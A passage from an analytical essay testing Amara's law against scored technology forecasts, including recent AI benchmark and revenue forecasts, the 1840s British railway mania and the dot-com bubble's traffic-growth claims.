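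Measuring a technology's age also requires a start date. In 2017, Ridley described self-driving cars as in the early stages of the pattern. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 blog post, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a motorway outside Munich. Counting fifteen years from 1987 gives 2002, while counting from 2017 gives 2032.

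To his credit, Ridley put dates on his forecast. He expected a rash of reports in about 2027 that self-driving cars had failed to live up to their promise, and expected this pessimism to look foolish by about 2037, with autonomous vehicles suddenly "popping up everywhere". As of August 2026, according to Brooks, the leading American operator, Waymo, had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. This could count as the disappointment Ridley predicted or as an early arrival that contradicts him, because he didn't say how many vehicles would settle the matter.

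### What would count against the law?

The same freedom to choose the time spans makes Amara's law in general hard to refute. In Bill Gates's version, which WIST quotes, the short run is two years and the long run is ten, while Ridley uses ten and twenty. A forecast for ten years ahead is therefore too low according to Gates and too high according to Ridley. The long run can also be much longer than either of them says. Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and that each technology that reshaped the world's economy first needed over 50 years of large-scale deployment.

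If nobody fixes these numbers, almost any record fits the law. A technology that has disappointed people for thirty years may still be in its short run, and one that beat the forecasts after three years may already be past it. If people first expected too little and later too much, the record would be hard to reconcile with the law, but a defender could measure from a later date, when enthusiasm was higher, and wait for the effect to catch up with expectations again.

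Brooks's verdict on blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, has changed. In 2017 he listed it among technologies that had gone from big promises through disappointment to growing confidence, beyond original expectations. In 2026 he listed it among past objects of hype and called it "pretty much gone now". Both were informal remarks in blog posts, but they are hard to reconcile, because a technology that has faded away can hardly have outgrown its forecasts for good. Brooks also accepts that the second half of Amara's law never comes true for some technologies. His example is Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. Every company set up to commercialise it has closed.

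The choice of effect matters as much as the choice of years. Brooks calls GPS a great example of both sides of the law. The American military was slow to accept it even for its original purpose, precise bombing. Its larger effects came from other uses, such as synchronising the electricity grid and deciding which variety of seed to plant in which part of a field. The forecast for bombing was too early, but nobody overestimated GPS as a farming tool in 1978, because nobody had thought of using it that way. Both halves of Amara's law appear only when someone adds all the uses together, which requires a common unit such as money.

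Amara's law describes what people "tend" to do, so a single failure like Hyperloop can't refute it. But "tend" could mean several things, including that the law holds for technologies in total or that it holds for most of them individually. Suppose that people expect each of ten technologies to have an effect of 100 in twenty years, and that nine reach 20 and one reaches 2,000. The total is 2,180 against a forecast of 1,000, so people have badly underestimated technology as a whole while overestimating nine technologies out of ten. Amara's law would hold for an investor who owned a share of all ten, but someone who wanted to know about one particular technology would do better to bet against it.

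Even if each half of Amara's law holds for most technologies, a technology that disappoints people early may still be unlikely to exceed its long-run forecast. If people overestimate 60 technologies out of 100 in the short run and underestimate 60 out of 100 in the long run, the two groups might share only 20 members. Only one in three of the early disappointments would then exceed its long-run forecast.

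To make the law testable, someone would have to settle all this before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, in 2027 a named panel could forecast what share of American firms will use each of 100 new technologies in 2032 and in 2047. Abandoned technologies would stay on the list and count as zero. The law would predict that, for more than half of the technologies, the panel's 2032 figure will be too high and its 2047 figure too low. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors at the two dates were unrelated, about 25 technologies would show this pattern by chance.

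Researchers already score other kinds of technology forecast in this way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on Moore's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year, with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which it falls as total production grows. The researchers group the forecasts by how many years ahead they look and average the squared errors in each group. They put little weight on the results for the longest distances because few forecasts reach that far, and a test of Amara's law would face the same shortage. It would also have to keep the sign of each error, which squaring removes, because Amara's law is about whether forecasts are too high or too low.

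## Are short-range forecasts too early and long-range forecasts too late?

The forecasts that researchers have scored so far mostly don't show this pattern. Many technologies arrive later than people predicted, but this happens at both long and short range, and people have recently underestimated AI's abilities even a year or three ahead. The evidence is thin because few studies record whether a wrong forecast was too early or too late.

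### What pattern would support the law?

A forecast's error is the actual year minus the forecast year. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2010. If it arrived in 2013, the error is +3 and the forecast was too early. If it arrived in 2006, the error is −4 and the forecast was too late. The forecast's *horizon* is the number of years from when it was made to the predicted year, which is ten in this example.

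Amara's law predicts that forecast errors will be positive at short horizons and negative at long ones. Plotted against the horizon, the errors should slope downwards and cross zero somewhere in the middle.

A proper test of Amara's law needs both the sign of each forecast's error and the forecast's horizon. Forecasts often become less accurate as the horizon grows, but this doesn't confirm the law, because the larger errors could be in both directions. An average error of zero doesn't refute the law either. If five-year forecasts are typically three years too early and thirty-year forecasts three years too late, an equal mix of the two averages zero and still fits the law.

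Many forecasters also say that something will happen *by* a certain year. If they say "by 2000" and it happens in 1975, a judge marks the forecast correct, even if they privately expected it in 1999. Scores for these forecasts can therefore show that an event missed its deadline, but not that it came earlier than the forecaster expected.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade fell in the top two. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts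 from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 of the 100 met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, while human hibernation was among the worst.

Every forecast on the list had the same horizon of up to 33 years, so the list can't show how the error changes with the horizon. It is evidence against any version of Amara's law in which the long run begins well before 33 years, such as Ridley's, in which people expect too little at twenty years. If Kahn and Wiener had expected too little, most of their innovations should have arrived before 2000, but more than half had not arrived by then. The grades do not show whether a successful forecast came true in 1975 or 1999, so they can't be used to measure the error in years.

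Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list was more than 83 per cent likely.

About 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50 per cent in the other fields. The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far more change than came in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Whether a forecast was too early or too late apparently depended more on the technology than on how far ahead the forecast was.

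Two studies by the same American research firm come closer to a real test. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. They had verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon either side of the named year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six.

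Their even split is for all horizons together, so positive errors at short range could be cancelling negative errors at long range. They also removed horizons of more than twenty years as outliers, which leaves out much of the range where the second half of the law ought to apply.

The follow-up study looked only at horizons of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from documents published between the 1960s and 2000, including reports from NASA and the United Nations. The same 30 per cent rule gave these success rates:

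| Horizon | Fye and colleagues | Mullins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 38–39% | Not covered |
| 6–10 years | 38–39% | 34% (ten years only) |
| 11–20 years | 14% | 33% |
| More than 20 years | Removed | 36% |

Surprisingly, the same rule gave a success rate of 14 per cent in one study and about 35 per cent in the other. Mullins included subjects such as population, but that doesn't explain the difference, because her technology forecasts did just as well as the rest, at 37 per cent. The choice of documents probably matters more. In a NASA report that extrapolated from data, 19 of the 28 forecasts succeeded, while in a 1964 RAND study that mostly polled experts, 10 or 11 out of about 60 did. A sample with more reports like NASA's would have made long-range forecasting look much easier.

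Mullins also plotted the signed errors against the forecast horizon, which is the comparison needed to test Amara's law. The errors showed no downward slope and were equally likely to fall on either side of zero. The trend line tilted slightly upwards, the opposite of what the law predicts, because of 12 forecasts whose events came more than 23 years late. Mullins left those 12 out of the later analysis.

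Long-range forecasts did much better in a study of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about 2020 from sources published in the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored their accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

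Differences in scoring could explain most of the gap between 0.76 and the 14 per cent in Fye's study. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if someone had built and tested it, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020. Under that rule, a 1995 forecast of a drone for 2020 succeeds even if the drone flew in 2005. Under the 30 per cent rule it fails, because 2005 is more than seven and a half years from 2020. Kott and Perconti do not report whether forecasts erred early or late. They also scored only capability dates, because they decided that adoption depends too much on wars and markets to be a fair test of a technology forecast.

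The TechCast project forecast adoption, defined as the point when a technology would reach 30 per cent use in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti give its average error at a ten-year horizon as "+3/-1 years" but do not explain the signs. If plus means that adoption came later than forecast, the forecasts tended to be too early, as the first half of Amara's law would suggest.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, did not think it justified any major conclusions. In his review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he objects that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, it oddly treats a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 as a forecast of the year in which the population would reach that number.

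A more general problem, according to the review, is that old forecasts are too vague. In 1964 someone predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet might count, in which case the forecast was roughly on time if wide access means thousands of people, but too early by well over a decade if it means billions. A researcher looking for evidence for or against Amara's law could make many forecasts look too early or too late just by choosing definitions.

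### What forecasters got wrong about AI

The oldest forecasts of human-level AI were too early at long range as well as short. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. Ridley counts twenty years as the long run, but the forecasts at that range that had come due were too early.

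Large surveys of AI researchers give later dates, which nobody can check yet. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers moved that date to 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. Researchers in 2023 therefore thought 2061 was too late, but this supports the second half of Amara's law only if they turn out to be right.

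A reasonable number of shorter-range forecasts have now come due, and most concern *benchmarks*, standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. Many of these forecasts predict an amount for a fixed date. If the quantity is rising, predicting too low an amount is equivalent to predicting too late a date.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a forecasting website, with horizons from six months to over six years. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but the errors differed by subject. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. Prieto doubts that all the measures were relevant, since one tracked the world's fastest supercomputers,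 which mostly run scientific simulations.

A larger surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, had asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. By 2025, 38 of the survey's 172 questions had answers. Across the Olympiad question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

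The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The horizons were similar, so Amara's law cannot explain why the AI forecasts were too low and the climate forecasts too high. One difference is that a better model is enough to raise a benchmark score, but somebody has to build and pay for large plants to remove carbon dioxide.

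Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares some measures of AI use with benchmarks. It covers a survey in which 421 people forecast, roughly a year ahead, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The group was unusually optimistic, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Kind | Median forecast | Outcome | Progress |
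|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | Capability | 1.1 | 1.13 | As expected |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Capability | 40% | 40.7% | As expected |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Capability | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | Capability | 60% | 72.6% | Faster |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | Capability | 62% | 82% | Faster |
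| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Use | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | Public concern | 2% | 0.625% | Slower |

Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, even though forecasters had good reason to expect rapid growth. Part of the error arose because the survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. People who already thought AI was about to transform the world underestimated a single year's revenue.

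Revenue is only partial evidence of when AI has an impact. It shows that customers are paying for AI, but a firm can buy subscriptions for all its staff without producing more. Benchmarks are likewise only partial evidence of capability. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI system tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who make forecasts in monthly surveys. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project, and the surveys are due to continue through 2028. Researchers should eventually be able to compare the same people's errors at several horizons, which none of the earlier AI studies could do well, but most of the questions have not resolved yet.

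LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts about AI in science and medicine from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

Events that happen early enter the record first, which can make unbiased forecasts look too late. Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster predicted 61 events, all for 2050, and that one of them will happen each year from 2020 to 2080. Thirty of the forecasts are too late, 30 are too early and one is exactly right, so the average error is zero and the forecasts are unbiased.

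At the end of 2026, however, only the seven events from 2020 to 2026 have happened. Their errors run from −30 to −24 and average −27. The other 54 forecasts have no error yet, so they are missing from the calculation.

Suppose the same forecaster also predicted seven events for 2020, and they happened one a year from 2017 to 2023. All seven forecasts can be scored, and their average error is zero. A researcher comparing the two groups would find no bias at a horizon of four years and a very large bias towards dates that are too late at 34 years. Amara would seem to be right about the long run, even though the forecaster had no bias at either horizon.

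Nobody can measure a forecast's error until the event has happened, so an error measured today can't be larger than the current year minus the forecast year. For a forecast of 2050 seen from 2026, that limit is −24, and more data won't change it. The researchers surveyed in 2016, for example, expected AI to outperform surgeons by about 2053. If it does so in 2030, the forecast will have been 23 years too late, an error of −23. If it does so in 2076, the forecast will have been 23 years too early, but nobody will be able to record that error for another fifty years.

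The Olympiad result is open to the same objection, because forecasters were asked what year AI would win gold, and that kind of question is resolved when the event happens. The questions in Epoch AI's review are safer because they were about the end of 2025, a date that would arrive whether or not AI improved.

Waiting until every forecast is due does not fully solve the problem, because some events never happen. Mullins could calculate an error in years for only 236 of her 423 forecasts, because the rest had no arrival date. Expert forecasts, nearly all of them from the 1964 RAND study, were affected most, with arrival dates for only 19 of 58. Those 19 events came more than six years before the forecast date on average, which, taken alone, suggests that experts expect too little in the long run. But if most of the other 39 events have yet to happen or never will, the experts mainly expected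 too much.

Medical researchers face this difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They keep those patients in the calculation and record that each survived at least as long as the study followed them. Forecasts could be treated the same way. An event predicted for 2000 that had not happened by 2018 would count as at least 18 years late, and a forecast for 2050 would stay in the sample without being classed as too early or too late.

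### How much support does each half have?

The first half of Amara's law, about the short run, has some support when applied to deployment. The carbon removal and hydrogen forecasts fit it, and TechCast's adoption dates may too, but AI revenue is a large exception. The law's first half has little support when applied to capability. Fye and colleagues found no general tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late, and recent AI forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

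Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, gives another reason to separate forecasts of a technology from forecasts of its effects. He compared predictions Americans made over those fifty years with what happened, and found them significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself. Expertise made little difference. The result doesn't show whether forecasts of effects tend to be too early or too late, but it suggests that a forecaster with a good record on benchmarks deserves less trust about jobs or economic growth.

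Dated forecasts that have been checked against outcomes give almost no support to the second half of Amara's Law, that people underestimate technology's effects in the long run. Kahn and Wiener expected too much progress over 33 years, early AI forecasters expected too much over about 20, and Mullins found no tendency for forecasts to become too late as horizons lengthened. Electronics forecasts are the most favourable case for the claim, and even there Albright's panel found mainly that the forecasts had been right.

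These studies could still have missed much of what Amara had in mind, because they score only what somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti call the failure to count technologies that appeared without a forecast a profound limitation of their own work and of the field. For example, the use of GPS to plant seeds would not appear as an error in any of these samples, because no one in 1978 had given it a date. If people underestimate the long run mainly by failing to imagine what a technology will be used for, checking old predictions will miss most of the error. A fairer test would take the technologies that matter today and measure what share of their present uses anyone had foreseen, while also counting the predicted uses that never came.

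## What did the British railway mania get right and wrong?

Railway enthusiasts of the 1840s predicted the eventual size of Britain's network fairly well, but they expected it about seventy years too soon and greatly overestimated its profits. The technology already worked. Trains had carried passengers between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, and by 1845 railway revenue was more than 1 per cent of national income. The enthusiasts were therefore wrong about impact dates, and their mistake is little evidence of how well people forecast capability dates.

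### The boom, the crash and the building

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway paid its shareholders 9 to 10 per cent a year from 1835, and its success helped set off a first mania in the mid-1830s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes this boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The profits came slowly, and in 1841, during a long depression, a railway newspaper admitted that almost any other investment would have paid better. By 1844 dividends had risen, interest rates had fallen and the country had enjoyed two good harvests. People concluded that the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong.

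A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage that Parliament authorised is a good record of the second boom. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota.

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | Investment as share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue |
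|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8m | 1.0% | 2,044 | £4.5m |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0m | 1.0% | 2,148 | £5.0m |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1m | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1m |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0m | 5.2% | 3,036 | £7.5m |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9m | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4m |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1m | 5.7% | 5,345 | £9.8m |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1m | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7m |

The lines authorised from 1844 to 1846 were estimated to cost £154 million. In November 1845 *The Times* listed 1,263 further projects that promoters wanted to build. These would have cost £563 million, slightly more than Britain's national income that year.

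Investors could buy railway shares with little cash up front. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, explain that subscribers to a new line paid a 10 per cent deposit and owed the rest in instalments, known as calls, during construction. Paying in instalments magnified both gains and losses. Suppose an investor had paid the £5 deposit on a £50 share, and a fully paid share in the same company then rose to £55. The part-paid share would be worth about £10, double what the investor had paid. If the fully paid share instead fell to £45, the investor would lose the £5 and still owe £45.

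Odlyzko's index of railway share prices peaked at 167.9 in July 1845 and fell 64 per cent to a low of 60.5 in October 1849. The first drop came in the autumn of 1845, when potato blight and a poor harvest hurt the economy. A financial crisis followed in 1847, and in 1849 investigators exposed false accounting at companies run by George Hudson, the "Railway King". Shares in one of them, some owned by the novelist Charlotte Brontë, had risen from £50 to £120 and then fallen to £20.

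Construction continued throughout the crash. Spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. Odlyzko estimates that railway labourers outnumbered the British Army by about two to one that year. Companies had already spent so much that they preferred finishing a line for a small return to abandoning it for none. They opened almost 3,600 miles in the four years from 1846 to 1849, and total revenue rose every year. About half the mileage authorised from 1844 to 1846 was open by 1850. Companies completed some of the remainder soon afterwards and abandoned the rest, though later promoters revived some of the abandoned schemes.

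The network reached 10,433 miles in 1860 and peaked at about 24,000 in the early 1920s. Much of this growth required new money, so the eventual network was not simply a delayed return on the investments of 1845. Odlyzko (2022) finds in *The railway mania of the 1860s* that a third mania added about as much track as the one in the 1840s.

### How did the forecasts turn out?

Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to estimate a line's revenue. Observers counted the stagecoaches on nearby roads day and night for two weeks. The traffic takers then assumed that twice as many people would travel by train, usually at about two old pence a mile, and added the goods already carried by road.

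This simple method had worked well in the 1830s. On six prominent lines, revenue in 1843 was 80 per cent of what promoters had forecast in 1836, and by about 1845 it was probably within 5 or 10 per cent of the forecast. Odlyzko puts this down to luck, because several mistakes cancelled out. More people travelled than the traffic takers had expected, but they made shorter journeys and paid lower fares. The six lines cost twice what engineers had estimated, so they earned 4.5 per cent on their capital in 1843 instead of the promised 10.3 per cent.

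Investors misread this record because "traffic" could mean either passengers or revenue. In one comparison of 13 railways, passenger numbers in 1846 were 230 per cent of the original estimates. Promoters quoted such figures as proof that traffic takers were too cautious, although revenue had only roughly matched the forecasts. Dionysius Lardner, a popular science lecturer, had encouraged this belief in 1836 by saying that railways quadrupled the number of travellers.

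For the lines of the 1840s, forecasts and outcomes compare as follows:

| Measure | Forecast or expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Twice the number who went by coach | Higher than forecast from the start |
| Revenue, according to traffic takers | About £25m a year by 1850 or so, if companies built every line authorised in 1844–46 | £12.7m in 1850, with about half of those lines open |
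| Revenue, implied by investors' hopes | £30–60m a year by 1850 or so | £12.7m in 1850 |
| Construction cost | About £20,000 a mile | About 50% higher |
| Running costs | 40% of revenue | About 50% of revenue |
| Annual return | 7% according to traffic takers, 10% according to many investors | Average dividend of 2.9% on established lines by the end of 1850 |
| Length of network | 20,000–30,000 miles by 1850 or 1851 | 6,621 miles in 1850 |

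The comparison of total revenue is a little unfair to the traffic takers, since many of their lines did not yet exist. Odlyzko estimates that the new lines open by 1850 should have earned £9.1 million a year on the traffic takers' figures but earned £6 million at most, a shortfall of about a third. A major cause was double counting, as several companies each planned to carry the same coach passengers. For example, the promoters of a branch to Harrogate expected £20,000 a year, but it earned £10,557 because two other lines also reached the town.

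Odlyzko infers the investors' revenue forecast of £30–60 million from other things they said, since nobody published it. People expected £200–400 million to be invested by about 1850. A 10 per cent return on that would be £20–40 million, and if running costs took a third of revenue, the railways would have to collect £30–60 million. Revenue in 1845 was £6.1 million, so it would have had to grow five- to tenfold in about five years.

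The 10 per cent figure is the least certain step, since investors would have settled for less, but there is some evidence that they took it seriously. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway said he personally thought the company's 10 per cent dividend might not last. The shares fell about 5 per cent within two days.

### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 investors could have used simple arithmetic and published figures to see that railway revenue would fall far short of what they needed. A widely read book on the British economy put coach travel in 1834 at about 358 million passenger-miles. Doubling this and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million. Adding goods traffic in its usual proportion brings annual revenue to about £9 million.

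This calculation would have been too pessimistic. The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, with less track than the calculation allowed for, because the economy was growing and they carried over twice as much freight by value as the method predicted. Still, that was less than half of even the lower figure investors implicitly expected, so the warning would have been correct.

Lardner came closest to giving that warning at the time. In October 1846 he pointed out in the *Edinburgh Review* that 9,000 miles of railway would have to earn £27 million a year to pay even 5 per cent, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He devoted about 200 words of a 25,000-word article to this and did not tell readers to sell. Most other critics worried about whether the country could afford to build the railways, and hardly anyone asked whether enough people would use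 them.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, takes a more favourable view of the investors. He compared railway shares with those of banks, insurers, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Based on current dividends alone, and after adjusting for risk and size, railway shares were overpriced in 80 of those weeks. But average railway dividends rose from 4.4 per cent at the start of 1843 to 7.3 per cent in July 1847. When he also accounted for changes in each company's dividend over the following two years, railway shares were not overpriced in any week. When he included six years of changes, they were overpriced in 41 weeks.

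Campbell concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted. Most railways had paid dividends for only a few years, and in early 1845 nobody could have predicted the potato blight or known how many rival lines Parliament would approve. The results support his account of how people priced shares, but they don't show that the prices made sense for a long-term owner. Someone who planned to keep a share for ten years needed to know what would happen after the second year, and investors' expectations for those later years were wrong.

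The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Odlyzko considers his proof conclusive only from mid-1846, about a year after the peak, and thinks the case for mid-1845 is weaker. His argument is therefore better at showing that prices should have fallen faster than at showing that the peak itself was absurd.

Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake either. Campbell and Turner examined Parliament's lists of subscribers to new railways and found that merchants supplied 30.7 per cent of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied 1.2 per cent. One of the two lists left out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, so the study understates the share of small investors, and many subscribers may have sold to less experienced buyers. Even so, much of the money came from people who knew business well.

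In an earlier paper, *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested another rational explanation. As widespread adoption of a technology becomes more likely, its fortunes become tied to the whole economy's, and investors may demand a higher return for bearing that risk. This would push share prices down even if the technology was succeeding. They found little evidence that this had happened with railways.

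### What did railways do for the economy?

Shareholders' losses are a poor measure of what railways were worth to everyone else. Before railways, the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine, even where the roads were good. Economic historians try to measure the benefit through *social savings*, the extra cost of moving the same people and goods without trains. Citing work by Tim Leunig, Campbell accepts that the new lines saved travellers valuable time, though shareholders gained little from it.

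How much railways helped the wider economy remains in dispute. Britain's economy grew rapidly for a quarter-century from around 1850, and people were already arguing in that decade about how much railways had contributed. Some later historians think railways mattered less to the Industrial Revolution than people had supposed. Odlyzko regards them as one of several causes of the boom and doubts that anyone can definitively say how much each contributed. He also thinks there is a serious case that spending on railway construction kept Britain out of a depression in 1846–47, before the lines had carried much traffic.

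Companies probably could have achieved the same benefits with less track. Campbell cites Mark Casson's argument that they duplicated one another's routes more than was efficient. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the system was wasteful but thinks a central plan in the 1840s would likely have been worse, because so few people then understood how the economy grew.

People at the time were sometimes wrong even about the direction of an effect. Supporters and opponents of railways both expected the number of horses to fall, but it rose because passengers and goods still had to reach the station.

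### Does the mania fit Amara's law?

The first half of Amara's law fits the enthusiasts well, because they expected too much mileage, revenue and profit within about five years. It does not fit passenger numbers, which the traffic takers underestimated, or dividends over the next year or two, which investors predicted rather well.

Whether the mania fits the second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects, depends on the measure. In pounds, revenue eventually outgrew the forecasts. In 1859 the network reached 10,002 miles, about the length the traffic takers had assumed for 1850, and earned £24.4 million, almost exactly what they had forecast. Revenue took longer to reach the investors' figure of £60 million. Railway profits reached £28 million in 1875, so if running costs still took about half of revenue, revenue was then a little under £60 million.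 By 1905 it was £109.4 million.

But the economy had grown too. In 1850, £60 million would have been about 11 per cent of national income, whereas railway revenue in 1905 was 6 per cent. Sixty years after the boom, the effect was still well short of the forecast on that measure. The network peaked at 24,000 miles, which was within the range enthusiasts had predicted for 1850. Returns on capital stayed below 5 per cent in the early 1870s, less than half what many investors had hoped for.

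Even accurate estimates of social savings can't show whether people in the 1840s were right about the railways' total economic benefit, because there is no forecast of it from the time to compare with a modern estimate. People then had no reliable yearly figures for national income, and the surviving forecasts are of miles, passengers and money.

The traffic takers come closest to making both of Amara's errors. Their forecasts for the 1840s lines were too high at first, but traffic kept growing and later exceeded the forecasts. They assumed that traffic would jump when a line opened and then level off for good after the first year or so, which is a simpler mistake than expecting steady growth from something that compounds.

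Other people underestimated both the near and the distant future. In the early 1840s James Walker, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers, advised young engineers not to rely on Britain for work because railways already connected its main towns. *The Economist* wrote in September 1843 that most of England's great lines were finished. Over the next three years Parliament authorised four times as much railway as existed in 1843. In 1845 the Scottish satirist William Aytoun wrote about a ridiculous fictional railway through an empty Highland glen. By 1894 two railways ran through the valley that readers had identified as the glen.

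At least one person predicted the long run almost exactly. James Morrison, a merchant and Member of Parliament, wrote in 1846 that railways might earn £28 million a year within 20 or 30 years, on £560 million of capital. Investment reached £560 million in 1872, and profits reached £28 million in 1875. Morrison was campaigning for lower fares, so he had reason to stress how rich the companies would become. He seems not to have noticed that investors were counting on profits of that size in four or five years.

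## What did the dot-com bubble get right and wrong?

Forecasters in the late 1990s were right that the internet would spread around the world within a few years and that people would shop online. They were badly wrong about how fast internet traffic was growing, and their forecasts of online sales became less accurate as the boom went on. Investors also misjudged which companies would profit. Many of the firms they backed failed, and even Amazon's shares took about ten years to regain their 1999 high.

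### The boom and the crash

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to a peak of 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent to 1,114. It did not close above its peak until April 2015, so someone who bought the index at the top waited fifteen years to get their money back, even without adjusting for inflation.

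Telephone and network companies made the largest physical investments of the boom. They spent hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it borrowed, and laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 suggested that only a few per cent of American fibre was in use. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost is in digging the trench and extra strands add little. Still, the companies had borrowed against revenue that never came. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to false accounting. Its bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. The network, like the railways, outlasted many of the companies that built it.

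### Was internet traffic doubling every 100 days?

WorldCom's subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet *backbones*, the long-distance links that carry traffic between networks. The boom's most famous statistic was UUNET's estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues for the US Department of Commerce, cited this estimate. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, later wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, who ran the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

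Odlyzko, who was then at AT&T's research laboratories and later studied the railway mania, found in *Internet growth* that the true rate was much lower. He estimated that traffic on American backbones had roughly doubled every year since early 1997. Over four years, that makes traffic 16 times larger, compared with about 25,000 times if it doubled every 100 days.

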